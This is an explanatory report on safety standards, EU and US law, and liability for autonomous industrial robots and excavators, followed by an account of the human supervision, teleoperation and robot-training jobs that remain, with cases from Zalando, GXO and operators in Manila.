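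The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. A committee was still reviewing the committee draft, titled *Robotics*, in June 2026. According to ISO's project proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around.

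Warehouses that adopt humanoids before ISO finishes this work will have to rely heavily on their own risk assessments. The draft leaves the integration of robots into a workplace to a second part, which is to follow. It also excludes underground and nuclear work, and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls, so it would not cover most of the rescue robots that disaster teams use.

### Robot arms and their surroundings

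ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts because an arm is only one component of a working installation. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine and sets requirements for its maker. According to The Robot Report, the second part covers the whole application, including safeguards and risk assessment. It is mainly for the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, conveyor and barriers.

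According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the 2025 revision spells out the requirements for safety functions, divides robots into two classes for that purpose and adds cybersecurity. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people.

For a parcel arm, the maker provides a dependable stop, the integrator decides where the barriers and sensors go, and the warehouse keeps them working. The crew chief who clicks on a parcel is not responsible for protecting people from the arm, so if somebody opens the gate, the arm has to stop whether or not the crew chief is looking.

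International rules for mobile robots are less complete. In June 2026, ISO had only a working draft of a general standard for industrial mobile robots. The United States has a three-part standard, R15.08. According to ANSI, the third part, published in 2026, describes what the user must do to run the robots safely on a particular site. Site-specific requirements matter in a warehouse where the layout changes, because a robot that was safe in a wide aisle may not be safe after staff narrow the aisle with pallets.

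### Excavators and the all-stop control

Autonomous earthmoving machines have had their own standard, ISO 17757, since 2017. The current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), covers fully and partly autonomous machines. ISO confirmed it without changes in 2024.

The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) defines autonomous mode as one in which the machine performs all safety-critical functions without an operator. Every machine must be able to stop itself. A remote supervisor must also have an all-stop control for every machine in their charge. If the risk assessment shows a need, people on site get a separate device that stops the machines within range. After any of these remote stops, a person has to act before the machines can move again. Both remote stop systems remain in the current edition, according to the contents list published by DIN, the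 German standards institute.

The 2017 text recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and the start of braking. If the maximum is one second, the delay can add 1.5 metres to the three metres that the machine in the timing example travels while the supervisor reacts.

The site must also keep autonomous machines in a designated zone with controlled access, which may have a physical or virtual barrier. A flashing blue light on the machine indicates autonomous mode and a green one manual mode, so that workers on foot know whether there is a driver to signal to. The standard also lists ways a machine's perception can fail: it may detect an object late or not at all, misjudge its location or misidentify it. These failures matter more when a company like Bedrock removes the barriers.

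A separate standard covers remote control, and BSI, the British standards body, says it does not apply to autonomous control. If an excavator digs by itself but an operator can also drive it out of trouble remotely, the contractor may therefore need to apply both standards.

### What European law lets a supervisor do

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding and describes the remote supervisor's controls in unusual detail. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive that assumed a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. Its provisions on supervisors cover autonomous mobile machinery, such as an excavator or a warehouse vehicle, but not a parcel arm bolted to the floor.

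Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote person. The information must give that person a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them to dangers that require intervention. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and when the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

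The condition on starting protects an employee who could be clearing a blockage in a stopped machine while a supervisor many miles away sees only that the machine is ready to continue.

Under the regulation, a supervisor cannot replace automatic protection. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it commands. The machine must also either work inside an enclosed and protected zone or detect people and obstacles around it, and must do both if the risk assessment requires it.

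Read literally, these rules would restrict some of the ways supervisors already help robots. In DARPA's tunnel contest, the supervisor steered a robot through fog, which goes beyond stopping it, starting it or moving it to safety. A European machine would probably need a separate remote-control mode for that, with its own requirements, including an automatic stop if a valid signal does not arrive within a set time. Robots in the contest went on exploring after losing their link, but under these rules they would probably have to stop because they could no longer keep their supervisor informed.

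However, the rules allow one person to supervise many machines. They set no maximum number of machines per supervisor and do not explicitly require anyone to watch continuously. A system that alerts one person to trouble on any of 20 machines could comply, as long as the machines can protect people without that person's help.

### The AI Act and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers supervision more broadly, requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it. This oversight could help a supervisor who has several minutes to notice that an excavator is digging in the wrong place, but it would be too slow to save a worker two metres from the moving machine.

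Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which removed machinery from the products that must meet the act's high-risk requirements directly (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on human oversight, record-keeping and reports of serious incidents.

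European trade unions objected. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but the system keeps no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani fear that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. They add that technical standards can bridge the gap but cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

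They are more concerned about the content than the delay. August 2028 is also the new date for AI in products that remain directly under the act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the transfer need not mean that machinery gets its rules later than other products. But if the Commission misses its deadline, those other products will have binding AI rules and machinery will not.

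The rules also depend on which software counts as a safety component. A network that detects people and triggers the brakes clearly does, while one that chooses the next parcel probably does not. Ståhl and Romani warn that a narrower definition could leave out AI-supported braking.

### Employers' duties in the United States

American law places more of the responsibility on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the federal regulator, has traditionally covered robots through this duty and general machinery rules rather than a standard written for robots.

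Under the general rules, employers must guard dangerous moving parts. Before employees service a machine that could start unexpectedly, they usually have to shut off its power and lock the switch. An employee who enters a parcel arm's enclosure to clear a burst box should therefore have physical control over whether the arm can restart, rather than rely on a remote crew chief's promise not to restart it.

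Employees must follow the safety rules that apply to them, but this does not relieve the employer of its own duty. A company that knew its vehicles could hit people at a blind corner would have a weak defence if its only precaution was a supervisor with 40 video feeds. Voluntary standards can help show that an industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it.

### Securing the remote link

A link that lets a supervisor restart 20 excavators could also let an intruder restart them. The European Union requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units. Keeping the safety functions on the machine also limits the damage an intruder can do, provided nobody can switch them off over the same link. Manufacturers want more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements, and CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions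 in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone them to 11 December 2027. IBF Solutions reports that a planned European standard on protecting machines against corruption may come too late for companies to prepare by January 2027.

### Who is responsible after an accident

These rules give different people different duties, and investigators can compare those duties with what happened.

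| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Machine | Employer, site or integrator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Current, voluntary | Has dependable safety functions | Integrator assesses and safeguards the whole installation | Does not replace the safeguards |
| ISO 25785-1 | Unfinished | Stays safe although it needs power to balance | Left to a planned second part | Not the draft's main subject |
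| ISO 17757 | 2019 edition current, voluntary | Can stop itself and obeys remote stops | Controls access and trains staff | Can halt all machines and must act to restart them |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protects people without the supervisor's help | Gets instructions on working areas and danger zones | Can stop the machine, start it or move it to safety |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not directly applicable to machinery; matching rules due by 2 August 2028 | Allows effective oversight | Will depend on the new rules | Can understand, override and interrupt the system |
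| US workplace safety law | In force | Has guards on dangerous parts | Employer removes or controls recognised hazards | Follows the employer's safety rules |

Suppose an excavator hits a surveyor. If its sensors missed him in conditions the maker had approved, the maker is the obvious party to investigate. If the integrator mounted a scanner where the bucket blocked its view, the integrator may be at fault. The site owner may be responsible if a manager sent the surveyor into the autonomous zone without stopping work. A remote operator who restarted the machine without checking the camera feed would share the blame, but investigators should also ask how many other machines were waiting for that operator.

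Retrofits complicate responsibility for safety, because the company that built an excavator may have had no part in automating it. Under European Union rules, whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain new protective measures. A company that installs a self-driving kit on a contractor's excavator would probably take on these obligations, unless the original manufacturer had planned for the kit.

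A robot's maker can end up paying for an accident on a customer's site. In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan to fetch parts, and a one-ton retrieval robot struck and killed him. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million from Litton, whose subsidiary had made the system. Injured workers in the United States usually can't sue their own employer, because they receive workers' compensation instead, so lawsuits tend to target the maker or integrator, whether or not the employer was also at fault.

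### The supervisor as a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that an operator who had little control over an accident can still take the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

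In the best-known case involving a self-driving vehicle, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The car's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Federal investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's safety management. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

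The driver could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying attentive for hours at a time, which people are known to be bad at. A remote supervisor of 20 machines has much less control than she had. If a worker steps out two metres in front of a machine moving at 1.5 metres a second, the machine reaches the worker in 1.3 seconds, before a supervisor with a two-second reaction time can press stop. Blaming the supervisor for that accident would be wrong even if the job description included "ensuring safety".

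The 2017 edition of ISO 17757 defines the operator as the person with "control and responsibility" for an autonomous machine, although the machine performs every safety-critical function in autonomous mode. Ståhl and Romani want those who design, make and deploy the technology, rather than workers, to be responsible for new risks.

A good reply to Elish's concern is that somebody has to be accountable. If a site has no named person in charge, the maker can blame the integrator, the integrator can blame the site, and nobody may feel obliged to stop work after a near miss. A named person also gives workers someone to go to when a machine behaves strangely.

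That is a reason to name someone with enough authority to prevent accidents, who will seldom be the remote operator. A site manager can close an area, slow the machines down or refuse to let one operator take on ten more machines. The operator can fairly be held responsible for a narrower set of actions, such as ignoring a clear alert or restarting a machine without looking. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the operator could see, when each alert arrived and how long the machine took to respond to a command.

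## The human jobs that remain

Overseeing robots involves several jobs, and one person rarely does them all. On a building site, a manager decides where an excavator may dig, a remote operator intervenes when it needs help, and a mechanic replaces its worn hoses. Better software reduces the operator's work much more than the manager's or the mechanic's, because a person still has to take responsibility for the site and the machine still needs physical repairs.

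### Who does what

Titles vary between employers, and on a small site one person may do several of these tasks.

| Task | Warehouse | Building site | Disaster team | As robots improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and boundaries | Shift manager | Site manager | Incident commander | Stays: responsibility |
| Approve the start | Station supervisor | Site manager | Team leader | Stays: responsibility |
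| Answer exceptions | Crew chief or station staff | Remote operator | Robot operator | Shrinks |
| Recover a stuck machine by hand | Floor staff | Mechanic or equipment operator | Team member, if anyone can get in | Shrinks, but needs physical access |
| Check quality | Inspector | Surveyor | Specialist watching the video | Shrinks in part |
| Maintain equipment | Technician | Mechanic | Team technician | Stays: physical access |
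| Review incidents | Safety manager and supplier | Safety manager and supplier | Team leader | Stays: responsibility |
| Choose which interventions become training data | Supplier's engineers | Supplier's engineers | Researchers, after exercises | Shrinks in part |
| Suspend work | Shift manager | Site manager | Incident commander | Stays: responsibility |

A task left to people may take only a few minutes. Checking that an enclosure is empty and approving the start of a shift takes the same time however capable the robot is, but a manager can do it between other duties. A decision to suspend work may come up once a month, but someone with the authority to make it must be reachable on every shift. Setup can also involve physical work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *No Human Can Match This High-Speed Box-Unloading Robot Named After a Pickle*, an operator had to position Dill, an early truck-unloading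 robot, at the back of a trailer before it could work its way in.

Employers can organise the work of handling exceptions in two ways. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* explains that when one of the company's robots can't pick an item, the software either asks a remote operator to guide the robot or sends the container to a station where an employee picks the item by hand. The employee at the station has to be in the building, but a remote operator could work from another country.

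Maintenance tends to grow with the fleet, because each extra robot adds joints, grippers and batteries that wear out. Cameras can handle some quality checks, such as whether a parcel lies label side up, but somebody has to decide whether a shirt with a faint stain can go back on sale. Some of the work of choosing training data can also be automated. Sereact's system captures every pick, failure and recovery and uses them to update its model, according to PYMNTS. Engineers who get data this way probably spend less time collecting examples and more time deciding what counts as a good result.

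### Sorting Zalando's returns

In October 2026, Sereact's two-armed robots started sorting returned clothes for the online fashion retailer Zalando. They work at two centres run by the logistics company CEVA, in Greven, Germany, and Świebodzin, Poland. Returned clothes often arrive crumpled and badly packed, so the robots can't rely on a stored description of each product.

Sereact, Zalando and CEVA Logistics say employees will move into supervising the returns-handling stations, handling exceptions and checking quality (Begeek, *Sereact, Zalando et CEVA Logistics lancent le traitement automatisé des retours*, 2026). In the English version of the announcement, they promise less physical strain and "higher-value roles" (Post & Parcel, *First milestone in partnership to scale AI-powered returns handling across Europe*, 2026). All three companies have an interest in the robots' success, and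 Zalando has also invested in Sereact. They have not published how many employees have changed roles or what the new roles pay.

Suppose the robots at one centre sort 10,000 items a day, and a person would need a minute for each. Sorting by hand would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. At Sereact's reported rate of one request for remote help in 53,000 picks, the robots would need remote help about once every five days. At the higher rate that Körber gives, they would need it about 29 times a day, which would occupy one person for about half an hour if each request took a minute.

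Quality control would probably leave more work for people. Chris Walton, who runs contract logistics at CEVA, says manual quality checks are one of the things that make returns difficult. If one item in ten needed a one-minute inspection, the inspections would take about 17 hours a day, or two people's time. With one more person supervising the stations on each of two shifts, the centre would need about four people instead of 21. Unless the centre handled far more returns, the other 17 would need other duties. The companies' description could therefore be accurate for everyone who moves into a new role but leave out most of the original staff.

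Exceptions may also become rarer. Two weeks after the launch, Sereact and its partners announced a system that uses Nvidia's simulation software to train the robots further, with Zalando's returns as its first use (*Sereact, NVIDIA, Nebius, CEVA Logistics and Zalando Close the Training Loop*, 2026). A jacket that an employee has to untangle this month could become a training example for the next version of the model.

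CEVA's staff may not get all the new technical jobs either. The robots come as a service, so the customer pays a fee instead of buying them. Suppliers commonly maintain the equipment under such contracts, so a technician at Greven might work for Sereact.

Zalando had separately planned to close its own logistics centre in Erfurt, Germany, by September 2026. The works council, which represents employees, said the closure would affect more than 3,000 people, including temporary workers and service providers' staff. Popa notes that the German news agency dpa, which reported these figures in January, did not link the closure to automation, so the closure isn't evidence that robots replaced those workers. It does show one limit on the promise of new roles, because a worker who loses a job in Erfurt can't take one in Greven without moving or commuting across the country.

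### Humanoids at GXO

GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, has used humanoid robots for longer. *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has worked at GXO's Georgia site since June 2024 and has moved more than 100,000 totes. Over the 28 months to October 2026, that would be about 120 totes a day, which a person moving one every 30 seconds would match in an hour. The published total may be out of date, but on these figures Digit would have to move about eight times as many to match one employee's eight-hour shift.

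The announcements mainly describe the robots, so we have to infer the staff's work from what the robots do. Since Digit carries totes, employees presumably still fill and empty them, pick up whatever falls and stop the robot if something goes wrong. Agility, which supplies Digit, manages the fleet through its own cloud software and so takes on part of the supervision. GXO is now adding Digit at warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee, and plans to upgrade those sites to a new model that can work near people without a cage. Employees there would then share their workspace with the robot and would need training in how it moves and stops.

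Apptronik's Apollo could affect many more jobs. GXO's trials, which start in 2027, will cover picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes, according to Robotics & Automation News. These tasks make up a large share of the manual work in a warehouse. If the trials meet targets for productivity and safety, the first of the planned 1,000 robots will start work in North America in late 2027.

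The fan-out gives a rough estimate of how many supervising jobs there might be. If an Apollo worked as fast as a person and one person could handle the exceptions of 20 robots, 1,000 robots would do the work of 1,000 people and need 50 supervisors on duty. The robots would also need technicians, and slower robots would replace fewer people. But supervision would employ nearly as many people as the robots replaced only if the fan-out stayed very low.

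### Remote operators in Manila

The best-documented remote operators work in the Philippines and look after robots that restock drinks and other goods in Japanese convenience stores. The restocking resembles warehouse picking. The Tokyo company Telexistence has put its robots in the back rooms of more than 300 stores since 2022, and staff in Manila monitor them day and night, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. If a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it. This teleoperation demands more of a person than clicking on a picture, as a crew chief does.

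Astro Robotics employed just over 30 people to control robots in December 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), and about 60 by 2025. Employment can therefore grow as robots spread. But if a fleet grew to five times its size and each robot needed a tenth as much help, the number of operators would halve.

Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that each operator handles up to 50 robots and earns $250 to $315 a month, about as much as a call-centre agent. For a 40-hour week, that comes to about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour. An undated advertisement in Indeed's *Tokyo jobs in Pasig* offers new graduates 18,500 to 19,000 pesos a month for the same kind of work, which is near the top of the monthly range above.

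The figure of 50 robots per operator is probably a peak. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that problems occur about 4% of the time. If each robot needs a person's attention for 4% of its working time, one person can handle at most 25. The staff numbers suggest a similar ratio, since 60 people working 40 hours a week can keep about 14 on duty around the clock, or one for every 21 stores. An operator could manage 50 robots if most of them were idle, or if each problem took less time to fix than a normal restocking task.

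A worker's six-second answer to a robot's call for help costs six cents at $36 an hour, but only 0.3 cents at $1.80. Employers who can hire at the lower wage have little financial reason to eliminate the last few calls, and a stronger reason to move the work abroad. They can do this with any task that needs only a screen and a good connection.

Outsource Accelerator also mentions nausea from the headsets (cybersickness) and the risk that better automation will replace the operators. Telexistence is supplying data from the operators' work to a San Francisco start-up that is building fully autonomous robots. Jose Mari Lanuza, of the Manila research group Sigla, sees the jobs as part of a race among technology firms to find the cheapest labour. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, said workers had gone from losing their jobs to "becoming the watcher of the machine",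 but he expects people to remain part of a mixed workforce. These accounts of the Manila office all draw on one investigation by the news site Rest of World, so they are not independent evidence.

Companies can now also get remote operators from an outside supplier. Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, provides them to businesses whose robots can't yet finish a task alone, according to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026). A business could use such a service during a surge, but an operator who serves many customers will know each site less well. The arrangement also adds another company that can deny responsibility if something goes wrong.

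### People who teach robots

Other workers produce the examples that robots learn from, some by teleoperating a robot through the same movement repeatedly. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Chinese local governments have set up dozens of training centres and that one Shanghai company employs hundreds of young people in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons.

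A cheaper way to collect training data for robots is to have people wear cameras while they do their ordinary work. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times without explaining that the recordings would train robots. She learned this from the reporter who interviewed her for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Some people in India are paid by the hour for such recordings, but many others seem to be in her position. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls it exploitation.

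Kirubakaran's job may be fairly safe for now. Both Kapoor and Ravi Shankar, whose company Objectways collects and sells this kind of data, expect robots to cost more than workers in India. The recordings could affect workers in higher-wage countries sooner. The economist Amit Basole doubts that India's government could organise retraining quickly enough if robots became cheap.

In China, collecting data at home has become a part-time job, often for mothers. Hu (2026) reports in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* that stay-at-home mothers working part-time make up nearly 60% of a team of about 100 at one company, Longyu Big Data. Applicants must be between 18 and 40 and have finished high school. Many robot companies hire collectors through outsourcing firms, and the head of one such firm expects the work to move to smaller cities, where land and labour cost less.

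The retailer JD.com wants 10 million hours of recordings within two years and plans eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people, according to Rest of World. That is about 17 hours each if the work is divided equally. At the 20 yuan an hour that one woman in Shandong earns for filming her chores, each person would make about $50. Most participants would therefore earn a little extra money, and very few would have a lasting job.

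| Work | Pay | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator, Manila | $250–315 a month | Round-the-clock service, some work in a headset | Outsource Accelerator |
| Factory worker on camera, Karur | $90 a month, her ordinary wage | Six-day week, no explanation from the employer | NPR |
| Home-based data collector, China | $442–590 a month | Often part-time, around childcare | Hu |
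| Experienced data collector, smaller Chinese city | About $880–1,030 a month | Pay falls when there are fewer tasks | Hu |
| Woman filming her chores, Shandong | About $3 an hour | Six hours a day at home | Rest of World |

Living costs differ too much for the table to show who is best off, and several rows describe one person or one employer. The experienced collector considers his a good job for his city, and the woman in Shandong points out that nobody had paid her for housework before. How long this work will last is uncertain. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach was "very unproven". Companies will stop buying the recordings if the approach fails, and if it succeeds they will need fewer recordings of familiar tasks, though perhaps more of unfamiliar ones.

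All this work is easy to monitor. A head camera that records hand movements also records pauses and mistakes. A log of a remote operator's answers shows how long each one took and whether the robot then succeeded. An employer could use this log to rank operators by speed, which would encourage them to answer quickly rather than carefully.

### Safer jobs or fewer jobs

The hopeful view of these changes is most convincing where the workplace is dangerous or exhausting. Remote operators at Fukushima stay away from the radiation, and when an excavator's cab is empty, nobody spends a 12-hour day being shaken in it. Robots could plausibly reduce physical strain in warehouses too, given the intern's condition after racing Figure's robot.

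The physical tasks that remain, such as checking a sensor or fetching parts from a robot's storage rack, can be dangerous, as the accidents in South Korea and Michigan showed. As routine handling disappears, maintenance and recovery make up a larger share of the work on site. Total injuries could then fall while injuries per hour worked rise, so an employer that reports only the total could miss a growing danger to its technicians.

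Some of the remaining jobs are more skilled, but not every worker can get them. Surveyors, mechanics and site managers need years of experience and must work at or near the site. Remote operation and data collection are open to beginners. Outsource Accelerator describes the Manila jobs as more technical than content moderation, but the operators' pay does not reflect this. A warehouse worker who loses a sorting job might be able to start responding to robots' requests for help immediately, but that work is the most likely to move abroad or disappear.

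Employers can choose, to some extent, how far to divide the work. At a returns centre, one employee could supervise several stations, inspect doubtful clothes and clear jams by hand. The job would be varied, and somebody would stay near the machines. The company could instead have operators in Manila assist the robots remotely, leave maintenance to the supplier and hire inspectors through an agency. The second arrangement looks cheaper at Manila wages, but a remote operator can retrieve a dropped item only if the robot still works and can reach it. Otherwise, the centre would still have to pay somebody to be on site.
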